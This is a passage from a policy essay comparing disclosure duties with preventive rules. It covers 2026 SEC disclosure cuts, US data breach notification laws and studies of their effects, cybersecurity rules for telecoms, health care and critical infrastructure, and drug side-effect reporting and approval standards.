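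Most of the cuts to disclosure followed in 2026. Dunshee (2026), writing for the law firm Cooley, describes a group of proposals from May. One would let companies report twice a year instead of every quarter. Another would raise the threshold for the fullest disclosure duties from $700 million of publicly held shares to $2 billion and give every newly public company at least five years before those duties applied. Companies below the threshold would no longer need an auditor's opinion on their internal controls, a requirement that dates from the Enron reforms. A third would formally withdraw climate disclosure rules that the SEC adopted in 2024 but that never took effect.

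In September the SEC moved to scrap its rules on shareholder proposals and the "glossy" annual report that companies send to shareholders (Beyoud, 2026). In November it proposed that companies report the pay of two executives in most cases, down from five or more, and disclose an executive's perks only above $150,000 a year, up from $10,000 (SEC, 2026). The SEC had finalised none of the May proposals by June, and its plan for twice-yearly reports was still a proposal in late November.

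In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposals to Expand Emerging Growth Company Accommodations*, Atkins (2026) argues that investors would lose little. The share of companies entitled to lighter disclosure would rise from 52 to 81 percent, but the remaining companies account for about 93.5 percent of the value of publicly held shares. His view has a reasonable basis, because private companies disclose far less than public ones, so a lighter regime that drew more companies into the public market could increase the total information available. It is uncertain whether a lighter regime would draw them in.

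The plan for twice-yearly reports is harder to defend on these grounds, because it is open to the largest companies too. Zach (2026), in *US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent*, reports that it drew more opposition than any federal proposal before it. Much of that came from an organised campaign, and the number of letters is weak evidence about the plan's merits. The objections from professionals carry more weight, because everyone else's protection depends on these readers. Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, describes how the CFA Institute, which certifies investment analysts, and two groups representing financial advisers and planners warned of wider information gaps and higher costs. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), several accounting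 professors argue that the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harm.

The SEC justifies its proposal to end state review of unlisted offerings by pointing to federal disclosure, but it also proposes to reduce that disclosure for most companies. A disclosure duty is easier to cut than the preventive rule it replaced, because each cut looks like a small saving on paperwork.

### What expert readers can act on

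An unlisted trust might sell its shares at $10, spend $1 of that on sales commissions and disclose this in its prospectus. If the shares traded on an exchange, analysts would subtract the commission and the price would soon drop to about $9, so later buyers would not pay for it. But the trust sets its own price, and traders cannot bid it down. Each buyer can avoid the commission only by finding the figure, understanding it and declining to invest. As PIABA puts it, "a fully disclosed unfair structure is still unfair", and ordinary savers, unlike large institutions, cannot demand better terms before they invest.

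Expertise is therefore not enough unless experts can act on it in a way that also helps people who know nothing. Trading on a busy exchange is an unusually good way to do this because it is quick, pays the trader, and changes the price for everyone. This makes the gains in the 1964 study plausible, since the companies' shares already traded and the new reports gave traders information to use.

Traders, however, respond only to what affects a company's value, because they trade for profit. If a company expects to avoid paying for most of the damage it could do to its neighbours, its share price will not reflect that unpaid damage, even if traders are perfectly informed. Securities disclosure protects investors from companies, and its record is good evidence for disclosure only where the people harmed can sell their shares.

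## Data breach law requires notice more often than security

American states have made disclosure their main response to data breaches, even though victims cannot act on it the way shareholders can, by selling their shares. Many victims have never dealt with the company that held their data, and none can take the data back. Every state requires firms to notify people whose personal data has been exposed, but far fewer require ordinary businesses to protect that data.

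### From California to fifty states

In April 2002 hackers broke into a California state data centre that held payroll records on about 265,000 public employees. The employees learned of the breach only weeks later. The legislature passed the first breach notification law that year, and it took effect in July 2003. It requires businesses and state agencies to notify Californians when an unauthorised person has acquired their unencrypted personal information, such as a name together with a driving licence number.

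Joe Simitian, one of the law's sponsors, wanted people at risk to know that they should protect themselves and organisations to have a reason to improve their security. According to Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti's *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, he also wanted a bill that was likely to pass, because that matters a great deal to a new legislator. They add that legislators find it easier to adopt a policy once they can point to another state that has it. Bisogni and Asghari's *More Than a Suspect* (2020) counts ten states that enacted a notification law in 2005 and sixteen in 2006. Alabama and South Dakota were the last states to enact one, in 2018.

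Duties to protect the data spread more slowly. In 2019 the National Conference of State Legislatures counted at least 25 states with data security laws for private businesses, half the number with notification laws. Most of the security laws require "reasonable" security. Several more states have since adopted security duties through broader privacy laws, starting with Virginia's in 2021, although these laws usually exempt smaller firms.

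Notification laws did not stop every state from requiring security. California added a general security duty in a 2004 law, soon after its notification law took effect. Massachusetts passed a notification law in 2007, and since 2010 it has required a written security programme and encryption of personal data on laptops. New York took much longer, with a notification law in 2005 and a security duty in 2020. Alabama, which had no earlier notification law, enacted both duties in one statute.

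In California, breach reports also helped officials make the vague standard of "reasonable" security more precise. Since 2012 organisations have had to send the state attorney general a copy of any breach notice that goes to more than 500 residents. After analysing 657 breaches, the attorney general said in 2016 that an organisation lacked reasonable security if it had not adopted all the relevant safeguards on a list of 20 compiled by the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit body. This guidance does not bind the courts.

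### One breach from discovery to settlement

ChoicePoint, which sold consumer information, discovered in autumn 2004 that criminals posing as small businesses had opened accounts and bought people's records. Although nobody had hacked its computers, California law required notice because an unauthorised person had acquired the data.

The victim's home state determines which breach notice law applies, and in early 2005 only California had one. ChoicePoint therefore wrote to about 35,000 Californians that February. It said investigators had asked it to wait before notifying victims. After officials in other states protested, it wrote to victims across the country, eventually about 163,000 people.

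By 2009 at least 25 states required notice whenever an unauthorised person had probably acquired the data. Others would have required ChoicePoint to give notice only if the breach was likely to cause harm. A harm test spares people unnecessary notices, but the firm that lost the data decides whether harm is likely, and it saves money by concluding that the risk is low.

People who receive a breach notice can warn their bank, close accounts or freeze their credit report. A freeze stops lenders from checking the report, which makes it harder for a thief to borrow in their name. Romanosky and colleagues report that fewer than 10 percent of victims of the ChoicePoint breach accepted the company's offer of free credit monitoring.

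The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, linked at least 800 cases of identity theft to the breach. In a 2006 settlement, ChoicePoint agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and $5 million to compensate victims. It also agreed to maintain a security programme, with an outside audit every two years for 20 years, but this preventive duty came only after criminals had the data.

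### How notice is supposed to reduce harm

Simitian's first aim depends on victims acting on the letter, and many do not. In one FTC survey, 44 percent of identity theft victims had ignored breach letters. They may think their risk is low or a credit freeze is too much trouble. Letters have also often omitted which data the firm lost. Fred Cate, a law professor quoted by Romanosky and colleagues, objects that notices are too little if breaches cause real harm and a needless expense if they don't.

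Simitian's second aim depends on firms wanting to avoid the cost of a notice, which includes letters, call centres, lawsuits and lost customers. This may not be enough to make them buy a worthwhile safeguard. For example, a firm might lose $2 million from a breach if it can keep the breach secret and $10 million if it must announce it, while its customers lose another $30 million either way. If a safeguard costing $300,000 a year cut the annual chance of a breach from 5 to 3 percent, it would save the firm $40,000 a year under secrecy and $200,000 under a notice requirement, so the firm wouldn't buy it in either case. The safeguard would save society $800,000 a year. In this example, the notice requirement gives the firm more reason to buy the safeguard, but not enough.

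Breach costs vary too much to show how large the incentive is. The retailer TJX reported costs of $178 million from a breach of over 47 million customer records, or less than $4 a record. A year later its quarterly profits had grown by 47 percent. ChoicePoint's $26 million in fines and fees came to about $160 per victim. Saul Ewing's *Three Healthcare Cybersecurity Items* summarises an IBM survey of 602 breached organisations in which the average American breach cost $11.5 million in 2025–26. Vaaler (2023) adds in *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could* that firms can insure against the loss instead of preventing it.

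Most state laws exempt encrypted data from the notification duty. This makes the notice rule a little like a design standard, because it favours a particular technology. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, tested whether encryption reduced data losses at American hospitals. They found no fall in publicised losses among hospitals that used it, and more losses from internal fraud and missing equipment. Encryption does not stop an employee who has a password, and staff who trust it may become careless with laptops. The result is surprising because encryption should have reduced publicised losses even if it prevented none, by making some notices unnecessary. But hospitals that bought encryption may also have had more digital data to lose.

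### What the studies found

Romanosky and colleagues studied identity theft complaints made to the FTC from all fifty states, in six-month periods from 2002 to 2009. Like Agrawal's study of blue sky laws, theirs relied on states adopting their laws at different times. It controlled for income, unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud. In the published version (2011), they estimated that breach notification laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 percent on average. In an earlier draft, the estimate was 5.7 percent, with a confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8 percent. In a 2008 version with fewer years of data, they found no significant effect.

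The complaints do not record whether a breach caused the theft, so the estimate measures the fall in all reported identity theft. According to the published paper, no more than 35 percent of known identity thefts come from corporate breaches. If the laws affected only those thefts, they must have prevented about one in six of them. Letters that most people ignore probably would not have prevented that many unless firms also improved their security. Stricter laws did not work better than weaker ones, and in the draft, the effect was clearest about a year after adoption, with little sign that it lasted. Victims may have taken more care at first and then grown used to the letters.

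Bisogni and Asghari extended the period to 2005–2017 and criticised the earlier method for assuming that states would have followed parallel trends without the laws, which they found did not hold for the number of breaches. They used a statistical model that assumes states share a common pattern but lets each differ from it, and concluded that notification laws still slightly reduce identity theft. They also found that publicly known breaches rose by about 28 percent where the state attorney general published the notices, which only ten states did in 2019.

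Who receives the notice may matter more than whether a state has a law at all. In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) compared laws by their provisions and found that identity theft reports fell by about 10 percent where firms also had to notify state regulators, but rose by 4 percent under laws that required notice even of low-risk breaches. Regulators, unlike customers, can investigate the firm. The rise may mean only that people who receive more letters file more complaints.

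Studies disagree on whether notification laws reduce breaches. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states adopted the laws. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* found a significant fall. It also found that firms subject to the laws were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise. Both compared firms or states before and after the laws. As with near misses, recorded breaches depend on how much firms report, so a law can raise the recorded number even as actual breaches fall. A fall in recorded breaches is therefore more surprising than no change. The appointments are useful evidence because they do not depend on breach counts.

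The economist Raviv Murciano-Goroff examined the web server software that American firms were running instead of counting breaches. Outdated versions contain known weaknesses, so the software's age shows whether a firm is keeping up with basic security, even if nobody attacks it. Murciano-Goroff found that disclosure laws led firms to use newer software. This supports Simitian's second aim, but the improvement was small, and server software is only one of many things a firm must maintain.

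Privacy law scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue in *Breached!* (2022) that the law concentrates too much on the breach itself. Notification starts after the data is gone, and penalties then fall mainly on the organisation that lost it, although software makers and others may have made the attack possible. Solove and Hartzog want the law to make all of these organisations responsible for prevention before an attack occurs. Small gains from notification are consistent with their argument but not necessarily worthless, and notices are also how researchers and legislators know how often breaches occur.

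### A security ruling for telephone networks

By the end of 2024, Chinese state-linked hackers known as Salt Typhoon had penetrated at least nine American telecommunications companies. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates them, responded by reinterpreting a 1994 wiretap law that requires carriers to prevent anyone from intercepting calls through their equipment without lawful authority. The commission ruled that carriers must therefore secure their networks against unauthorised access. It also proposed requiring them to write cybersecurity plans and certify them every year, which would have been a management rule.

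In November 2025, under new leadership, the commission voted two to one to withdraw the ruling and the proposal. The majority argued that the ruling had misread the 1994 law and would not have worked. It pointed to carriers' voluntary promises to patch equipment faster and share threat information. The dissenting commissioner, Anna Gomez, objected that unenforceable promises would not stop the next attack.

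The commission's breach-reporting rules fared differently. In 2016 it adopted a privacy order that required broadband providers to take reasonable security measures and report breaches. Congress cancelled the whole order in 2017, under a law that also bars an agency from reissuing a cancelled rule in substantially the same form. In December 2023 the commission adopted new breach-reporting rules for telephone companies without the rest of the order. Companies sued, and in August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the rules, reasoning that a reporting duty alone was not substantially the same as the 2016 order.

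By the end of 2025, the breach reporting duty was still in force, but the commission had withdrawn the network-security duty. This is the clearest repeal of a preventive rule in American data security law. However, the ruling that imposed the duty was only ten months old, and the commission did not base its withdrawal on the existence of breach reports. A change of administration and a weak legal basis explain the withdrawal better than displacement by reporting rules does. The commission also kept an older rule that requires carriers to take reasonable measures to protect customers' call records, but it has no comparable rule for the networks that Salt Typhoon entered.

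### SolarWinds and the limits of securities law

The SEC adopted its cyber-incident rule in July 2023. A listed company that suffers an incident must decide without unreasonable delay whether the incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. If it is, the company has four business days to describe the incident and its likely effects in a public filing. The US attorney general can delay the filing on national security or public safety grounds. Each year, companies must also describe their processes, "if any", for managing cyber risk. A company with no such processes can comply by disclosing that it has none.

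The SEC also tried to enforce security itself, through a case against SolarWinds. Russian hackers had hidden code in updates to the company's network software, which up to 18,000 customers installed in 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, partly for misleading investors about its defences. It also relied on a 1977 law that requires companies to keep "internal accounting controls" so that nobody has access to their assets without management's permission. The SEC reasoned that source code and databases were assets, so weak passwords and poor access controls broke the law. In June 2024 the printing company R.R. Donnelley paid $2.125 million to settle an SEC case based on similar reasoning.

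In July 2024 federal judge Paul Engelmayer rejected this reading because the phrase refers to financial accounting. He let the SEC continue with its claim that a security statement on SolarWinds' website was misleading. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025.

If the SEC had won on accounting controls, every listed company would have had a general duty to secure its systems, without any debate in Congress. The ruling left companies free to have weak security as long as they do not mislead investors about it. The SEC's loss fits Dalley's argument that the agency turns to disclosure where it lacks the authority to regulate directly. It is not evidence that disclosure duties displace security standards, since the judge was interpreting a law written decades before any breach-reporting duty.

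### Health data had a security rule first

The US Department of Health and Human Services issued a Security Rule for electronic health data in 2003 under HIPAA, a 1996 law. Congress added a federal duty to notify patients of breaches only in 2009. The order was similar in consumer finance, where the FTC has required non-bank lenders and other firms to safeguard customer data since 2003 but to report large breaches to the agency only since 2024. Notification duties cannot have displaced these standards, which already existed, although they could have reduced the pressure to update them.

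A hospital or insurer must notify patients within 60 days of discovering a breach. If more than 500 people are affected, it must also tell HHS within that time and usually the news media. The Security Rule lets a hospital leave data unencrypted if it documents why encryption is not reasonable in its circumstances. But the notification rule exempts data that outsiders cannot read, which HHS guidance defines using technical standards from NIST, the federal standards institute (EHR Association, 2026). A hospital therefore has a reason to encrypt its data even when the Security Rule does not require it.

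Reports to HHS can also lead to enforcement. In June 2026, HHS (2026) announced a settlement with the employee benefit plans of the retailer Spencer Gifts after a ransomware investigation.

A large rise between 2018 and 2023 in reported breaches affecting 500 or more people prompted HHS to propose a stronger Security Rule in January 2025, according to Bourque (2026) in *HIPAA Security Rule Amendments Now Projected for July 2027*. The proposal would require encryption, more than one proof of identity at login, a scan for weaknesses every six months and a simulated attack every year, according to Drummond Group's *The HIPAA Security Rule Delay Shouldn’t Change Your Compliance Obligations*. Health organisations would also have to be able to restore their systems within 72 hours.

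The proposal has stalled. HHS received nearly 5,000 comments on it, Fierce Healthcare reports. HHS estimated that it would cost $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four, and The HIPAA Journal warns that small and rural providers could least afford it. The law firm DWT's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS has postponed the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and moved it from its "final rule stage" to its "long term actions". The firm suspects that HHS will adopt only the less controversial parts.

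Some of the industry's objections concern drafting. The EHR Association, which represents makers of health record software, complains that the proposal would require passwords to follow "current authoritative source recommendations" without naming a source. It wants HHS to name existing federal guidance and has also argued for a new proposal, which would cause further delay.

HHS can eventually finish a contested rule. In November 2026, it issued changes to HIPAA's separate Privacy Rule that support record sharing between providers and strengthen patients' rights to see their own records. Those changes took almost six years from proposal to final rule, according to Alder (2026) in *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*. At the same pace, the security overhaul would arrive at the end of 2030. In the meantime, hospitals will have to report breaches under a rule already in force.

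### Europe requires both

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires both security and notice. An organisation must protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk. If it becomes aware of a breach, it must notify the national data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

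The authority that receives the report can therefore ask whether the organisation broke the security rule. In 2018 British Airways reported that attackers had taken customers' payment details from its systems. The British authority investigated and in 2020 fined the airline £20 million under the GDPR for security failures that exposed the data of more than 400,000 people. Bisogni and Asghari point out that European authorities can impose such fines without proof that anyone lost money, whereas an American who sues over a breach generally has to show economic harm.

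The risk of a fine gives firms a reason to hide breaches as well as to prevent them. The GDPR addresses this by also penalising failure to report, but authorities can punish only the failures they discover.

European officials have also begun to question how much reporting they need. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to require reports to authorities only for high-risk breaches and to extend the deadline to 96 hours, while keeping the security duty. In the same month, American telecom regulators withdrew a security duty but left their reporting rules in place.

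A 2022 European directive on essential services such as energy, transport and health also requires firms to manage their cyber risks and to send a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours.

### Reporting for critical infrastructure

The United States began with reporting for many of the same services. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, after the SolarWinds attack and a 2021 ransomware attack that shut the Colonial fuel pipeline. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) explains that the act replaces voluntary reports with mandatory ones. The act does not require companies to secure their systems.

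Once a rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes effect, companies will have to report serious incidents to the agency within 72 hours of reasonably believing they have occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed Congress's October 2025 deadline. It sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA.

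A reporting duty can run into the same delays as a safety standard. Many companies asked CISA for a narrower rule that fits better with other reporting duties. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said "a lot of attention" had gone into this, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, by the law firm Wiley, described the White House review as a last chance for companies to press their case.

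The 2022 Act also generally bars officials from using a report to CISA as the basis for enforcement against the company that sent it, but it lets them use reports to develop security regulations. This protects companies that report honestly while still allowing preventive standards. It also means that a report will rarely lead to the kind of penalty British Airways faced.

Where regulators already had strong powers, they moved quickly from requiring reports to requiring security measures. In May 2021, weeks after the Colonial Pipeline attack, the Transportation Security Administration ordered major pipeline operators to report cyber incidents, and in July it ordered them to adopt specific protections against ransomware. By contrast, the Environmental Protection Agency told states in March 2023 to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems, but withdrew the instruction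 that October after several states and water industry groups challenged it in court.

The federal government also sets security requirements as a customer. Starks (2026) reports in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* that rules close to completion in October 2026 would require contractors that handle sensitive government data to follow NIST security standards and report breaches within 72 hours. Contractors that object can decline the work, so the government faces less resistance than when it regulates a whole industry.

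## Drug regulators require both side-effect reports and approval before sale

Companies need approval before they can sell a new prescription drug, and afterwards they must report the side effects they learn of. After more than sixty years of such reports, American and European regulators still require approval before sale. This makes drug law the main counterexample to the idea that regulation is drifting from prevention to disclosure. There is more reason to worry that regulators now accept less evidence before sale because they expect to learn more afterwards.

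### From labels to approval

The first general American drug law worked mostly through disclosure. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 punished false labels and made sellers declare certain ingredients, such as alcohol and opium, but it did not require anyone to test drugs. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. The company had checked the product's flavour but not its toxicity, and it killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA could seize the bottles only because the name "Elixir Sulfanilamide" falsely implied that they contained alcohol. If the company had called the product a solution, selling it would have been legal.

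A bill to replace the 1906 law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. After the deaths, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. A company could start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected.

Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in West Germany in 1957, exposed the weakness of this arrangement. Doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe malformations. It never went on general sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking the manufacturer for better data. A less persistent reviewer could have let the deadline pass. Opponents had already stripped much out of Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill when the story reached the front pages in July 1962. Congress then passed a stronger version. Since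 then a drug has needed the FDA's active approval, and the company has had to prove that it works, not only that it is safe. The same law made companies report side effects to the agency.

The Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Denmark responded to thalidomide by setting up the first national systems for reporting suspected side effects, and the World Health Organization (WHO) started an international programme, according to *Pharmacists’ Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*.

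Both American laws followed the kind of trouble story that usually produces a disclosure duty. The 1938 law may have differed because an existing disclosure law had plainly failed, since no patient could have judged the solvent from its name. As with American health data, the preventive standard came first, here by 24 years, though side-effect reports could still have weakened it later.

### Harms that trials are too small to find

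Companies usually test a drug on a few thousand people at most before sale. Suppose a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000. In trials with 3,000 people taking the drug, the chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − 0.9999^3,000, or about 26 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent would require about 30,000 people, and a single case would convince few reviewers, because patients also fall ill for other reasons. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 will suffer the side effect.

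Trials also tend to include few pregnant women or frail patients, and many end before slow harms appear. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* summarises a study which found that half of all new boxed warnings, the FDA's strongest label warning, came more than seven years after a drug's introduction.

A regulator could require trials of 30,000 people for every drug, but patients would then wait longer for useful drugs. Side-effect reports collected after sale can reveal some rare harms without that delay, as near-miss reports can in aviation.

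### One report, from the clinic to the label

In the United States, a doctor who suspects that a new drug caused a patient's liver failure can report the case to the FDA or the manufacturer, but federal law does not require it. A manufacturer that learns of the case must report it to the FDA within 15 calendar days if the reaction is serious and the label does not already mention it. Manufacturers include other reactions in periodic reports, due every quarter for three years after approval and once a year after that. In the European Union, companies have 15 days to report any serious suspected reaction and 90 days for the rest.

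The FDA adds the case to a database of millions of reports. Its staff look for drugs that are reported with a particular illness more often than expected, a pattern they call a signal. Reviewers then read the individual cases to check whether the illness began after the first dose, whether it faded when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether another medicine or disease could explain it. They may also search insurance records or require the manufacturer to run a study.

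If the reviewers conclude that the label needs a new warning, the FDA notifies the manufacturer, which has 30 days to propose one or explain why it disagrees. Talks are normally limited to another 30 days, after which the agency can order the change. For more serious risks, the FDA can restrict who may prescribe the drug or move to withdraw approval, although manufacturers often withdraw a drug themselves.

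Drugs are rarely withdrawn after a safety alert. *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* reports that about 5 to 7 percent of the drugs subject to alerts were withdrawn. It also found that a third of the agency's alerts led to restrictions on use, and that the agency often updated the official product information as well.

Approval before sale makes each side-effect report more useful. The FDA already holds the manufacturer's trial data, so reviewers can check whether a milder form of the reported problem appeared there. The agency also controls the drug's licence, which gives the manufacturer a strong reason to answer its questions.

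### What a signal measures

A common way to find signals is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of a drug's reports that name a certain event with the share among reports for all other drugs. The figures below are invented.

| | Reports naming the event | Reports of other events | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 500 | d = 99,500 | 100,000 |

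The ratio is [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]. Here the event makes up 3 percent of the drug's reports and 0.5 percent of reports for other drugs, so the ratio is 6. The drug would easily meet a widely used rule of thumb, which flags a drug when there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and a statistical test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation.

A ratio of 6 does not mean that the drug makes the event six times as likely, because the table doesn't show how many people took the drug. Thirty reports could come from 3,000 patients or from 3 million, and the ratio would be the same. Unrelated reports also change the ratio. If the drug causes nausea and doctors send in 2,000 reports of it, the event falls to 1 percent of the drug's reports and the ratio drops to 2, although the danger has not changed. If a newspaper story instead prompts 30 more reports of the event, the ratio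 rises to nearly 12.

The illness being treated can also distort the ratio. Reports about a diabetes drug will include complications of diabetes, whether or not the drug causes them. The ratio therefore helps reviewers decide which cases to read first, but it is a poor basis for withdrawing a drug.

### Most side effects go unreported

Doctors report only a small share of the side effects that occur. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review, cited in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, put under-reporting at 94 percent. Reporting can be just as low for severe reactions. In Canada, only 4 percent of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin dies and peels away, reached the national monitoring programme over six years. An Australian hospital did far better, with reports for 71.6 percent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. In 2025, *Hospital Pharmacists’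 Perspectives on Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting* still put under-reporting at up to 95 percent.

Under-reporting distorts signals less than one might expect from these numbers. If doctors reported 6 percent of every kind of reaction to every drug, the proportional reporting ratio would be the same as with complete reports. Uneven reporting does distort the ratio. Doctors are more likely to report a strange illness that follows soon after the first dose than a common one that appears a year later, so the ratio will tend to miss the common one.

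The legal deadlines do not fix this, because the 15 days begin when the company learns of a reaction, and a doctor who never connects the illness with the drug will not report it.

### Years between the first report and withdrawal

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers drugs that regulators or companies somewhere in the world withdrew for safety reasons, almost all of them between 1953 and 2013. For 71 percent of these drugs, the best evidence for withdrawal was case reports. Such reports therefore lead to withdrawal, the strictest possible action, more often than one would expect from such weak evidence.

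Drugs often stay on sale long after a harmful reaction is first reported. The median gap between the first published report of the reaction and the first withdrawal in any country was six years. For drugs launched after 1960 it was three years, but part of that improvement may not be real, because a recently launched drug can be in the sample only if it was withdrawn quickly. Onakpoya and colleagues also found that earlier first reports did not lead to correspondingly faster withdrawals. Much of the delay therefore seems to occur after the warning is public, while officials and companies decide how to respond.

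Some of that delay may be justified, because a regulator who acted on every early report would remove many good drugs. The sample includes only drugs that were eventually withdrawn, so it leaves out the suspicions that regulators investigated and rightly dismissed.

Countries also drew different conclusions about the same drugs. Only 43 of the 462 drugs were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in a single country. Withdrawals were least common in Africa, where the WHO found that 39 percent of countries lacked adequate regulatory capacity.

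Regulators have also come to rely less on case reports. Case reports were the best evidence for 85 percent of withdrawals among drugs launched in the 1950s, 64 percent among those launched in the 1990s, and 35 percent among those launched in 2000–2008, although the last group includes only 26 drugs.

### Vioxx

Vioxx, a Merck painkiller that the FDA approved in 1999, shows why case reports are sometimes not enough. In a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients published the next year, those on Vioxx had at least four times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and the trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group. The label did not include the finding until April 2002.

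Another Merck trial, meant to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, settled the question. This time the comparison group took a placebo. Among the 1,287 patients on Vioxx, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of the 1,299 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after some 80 million people had taken it.

Doctors' reports could hardly have produced this result. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis. In the trial, the events occurred in 3.6 percent of patients on Vioxx and 2 percent of the others, so more than half of those in the Vioxx group would probably have happened anyway. No doctor could tell from a single patient which ones the drug had caused. A controlled trial can detect a moderate rise in a common illness, whereas reports are best at finding rare and unusual reactions.

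Approval before sale also failed in this episode, because the evidence submitted in 1998 had not resolved the risk. Congress responded in 2007 mainly by strengthening the FDA's powers over drugs already on sale, allowing it to require new studies, order label changes and impose conditions on prescribing. Congress did not make companies run larger trials before approval.

### Faster approval in exchange for later studies

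By then the FDA had for years allowed some drugs on sale earlier if their makers promised more evidence. AIDS patients, many of whom expected to die before a normal review ended, had demanded quicker access, and in 1992 the agency created accelerated approval. According to BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, a company may show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as tumour size that should predict a benefit to patients, and then run a confirmatory trial.

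Approving drugs earlier in exchange for more evidence after sales begin often works. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 new cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. Of these, 33 later won full approval, 11 left the market and 8 still had accelerated approval. The FDA took some safety action on 36 of the 52, usually a new warning, at a median of 2.2 years after approval. Two drugs left the market for safety reasons. The study has no comparison group of drugs with ordinary approval, so it does not show how many of the safety actions resulted from the faster review.

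Companies have little reason to hurry the confirmatory trial, since the drug is already earning money and the result can only confirm its approval or endanger it. In 2022 the HHS inspector general found that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals since 1992 had unfinished confirmatory trials, and about a third of those 104 were past their planned completion date. Even a finished trial may not bring a quick decision. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, went on sale in 2011, and its confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023. By then Congress had let the agency require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, which shows that lawmakers can tighten the rules after seeing how companies behave.

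Required studies after approval are also common beyond accelerated approval. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that 97 of the 110 new drugs and biologics the FDA approved from 2009 to 2012 came with at least one. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes how, over a decade, the agency moved increasingly towards evaluating drugs over their whole life on the market. The FDA can also approve cancer drugs on surrogate endpoints without using accelerated approval. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over two decades were regular approvals for expanded uses that relied on such endpoints. Regular approval does not carry the same general duty to confirm the benefit as accelerated approval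 does.

*Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) covers 6,763 studies linked to the new drugs approved between 2016 and 2024. The number of studies behind each approval fell steadily, and from 2017 the most common number was one. Fewer studies do not necessarily mean worse evidence, since one large trial can outweigh two small ones and drugs for rare diseases have few patients to study. Companies and researchers also took longer on average to post their results than the legal limit of one year.

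Downing and colleagues (2017) found that about a third of the new drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 later needed a significant safety action, most often a boxed warning. This could mean that approval lets too many unsafe drugs through, or that the FDA was good at catching problems later. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* cites studies that link faster approvals to more later safety events, which supports the first reading. But companies seek faster approval mostly for drugs that treat serious diseases, and those drugs may be more toxic to begin with.

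### One trial as the default

In February 2026, FDA commissioner Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, who ran the agency's centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced that the FDA would normally require one main trial instead of two. They wrote in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that the change accompanied an effort to collect "robust data on all drugs and devices" after sale. This comes close to accepting less evidence before sale in exchange for more information afterwards.

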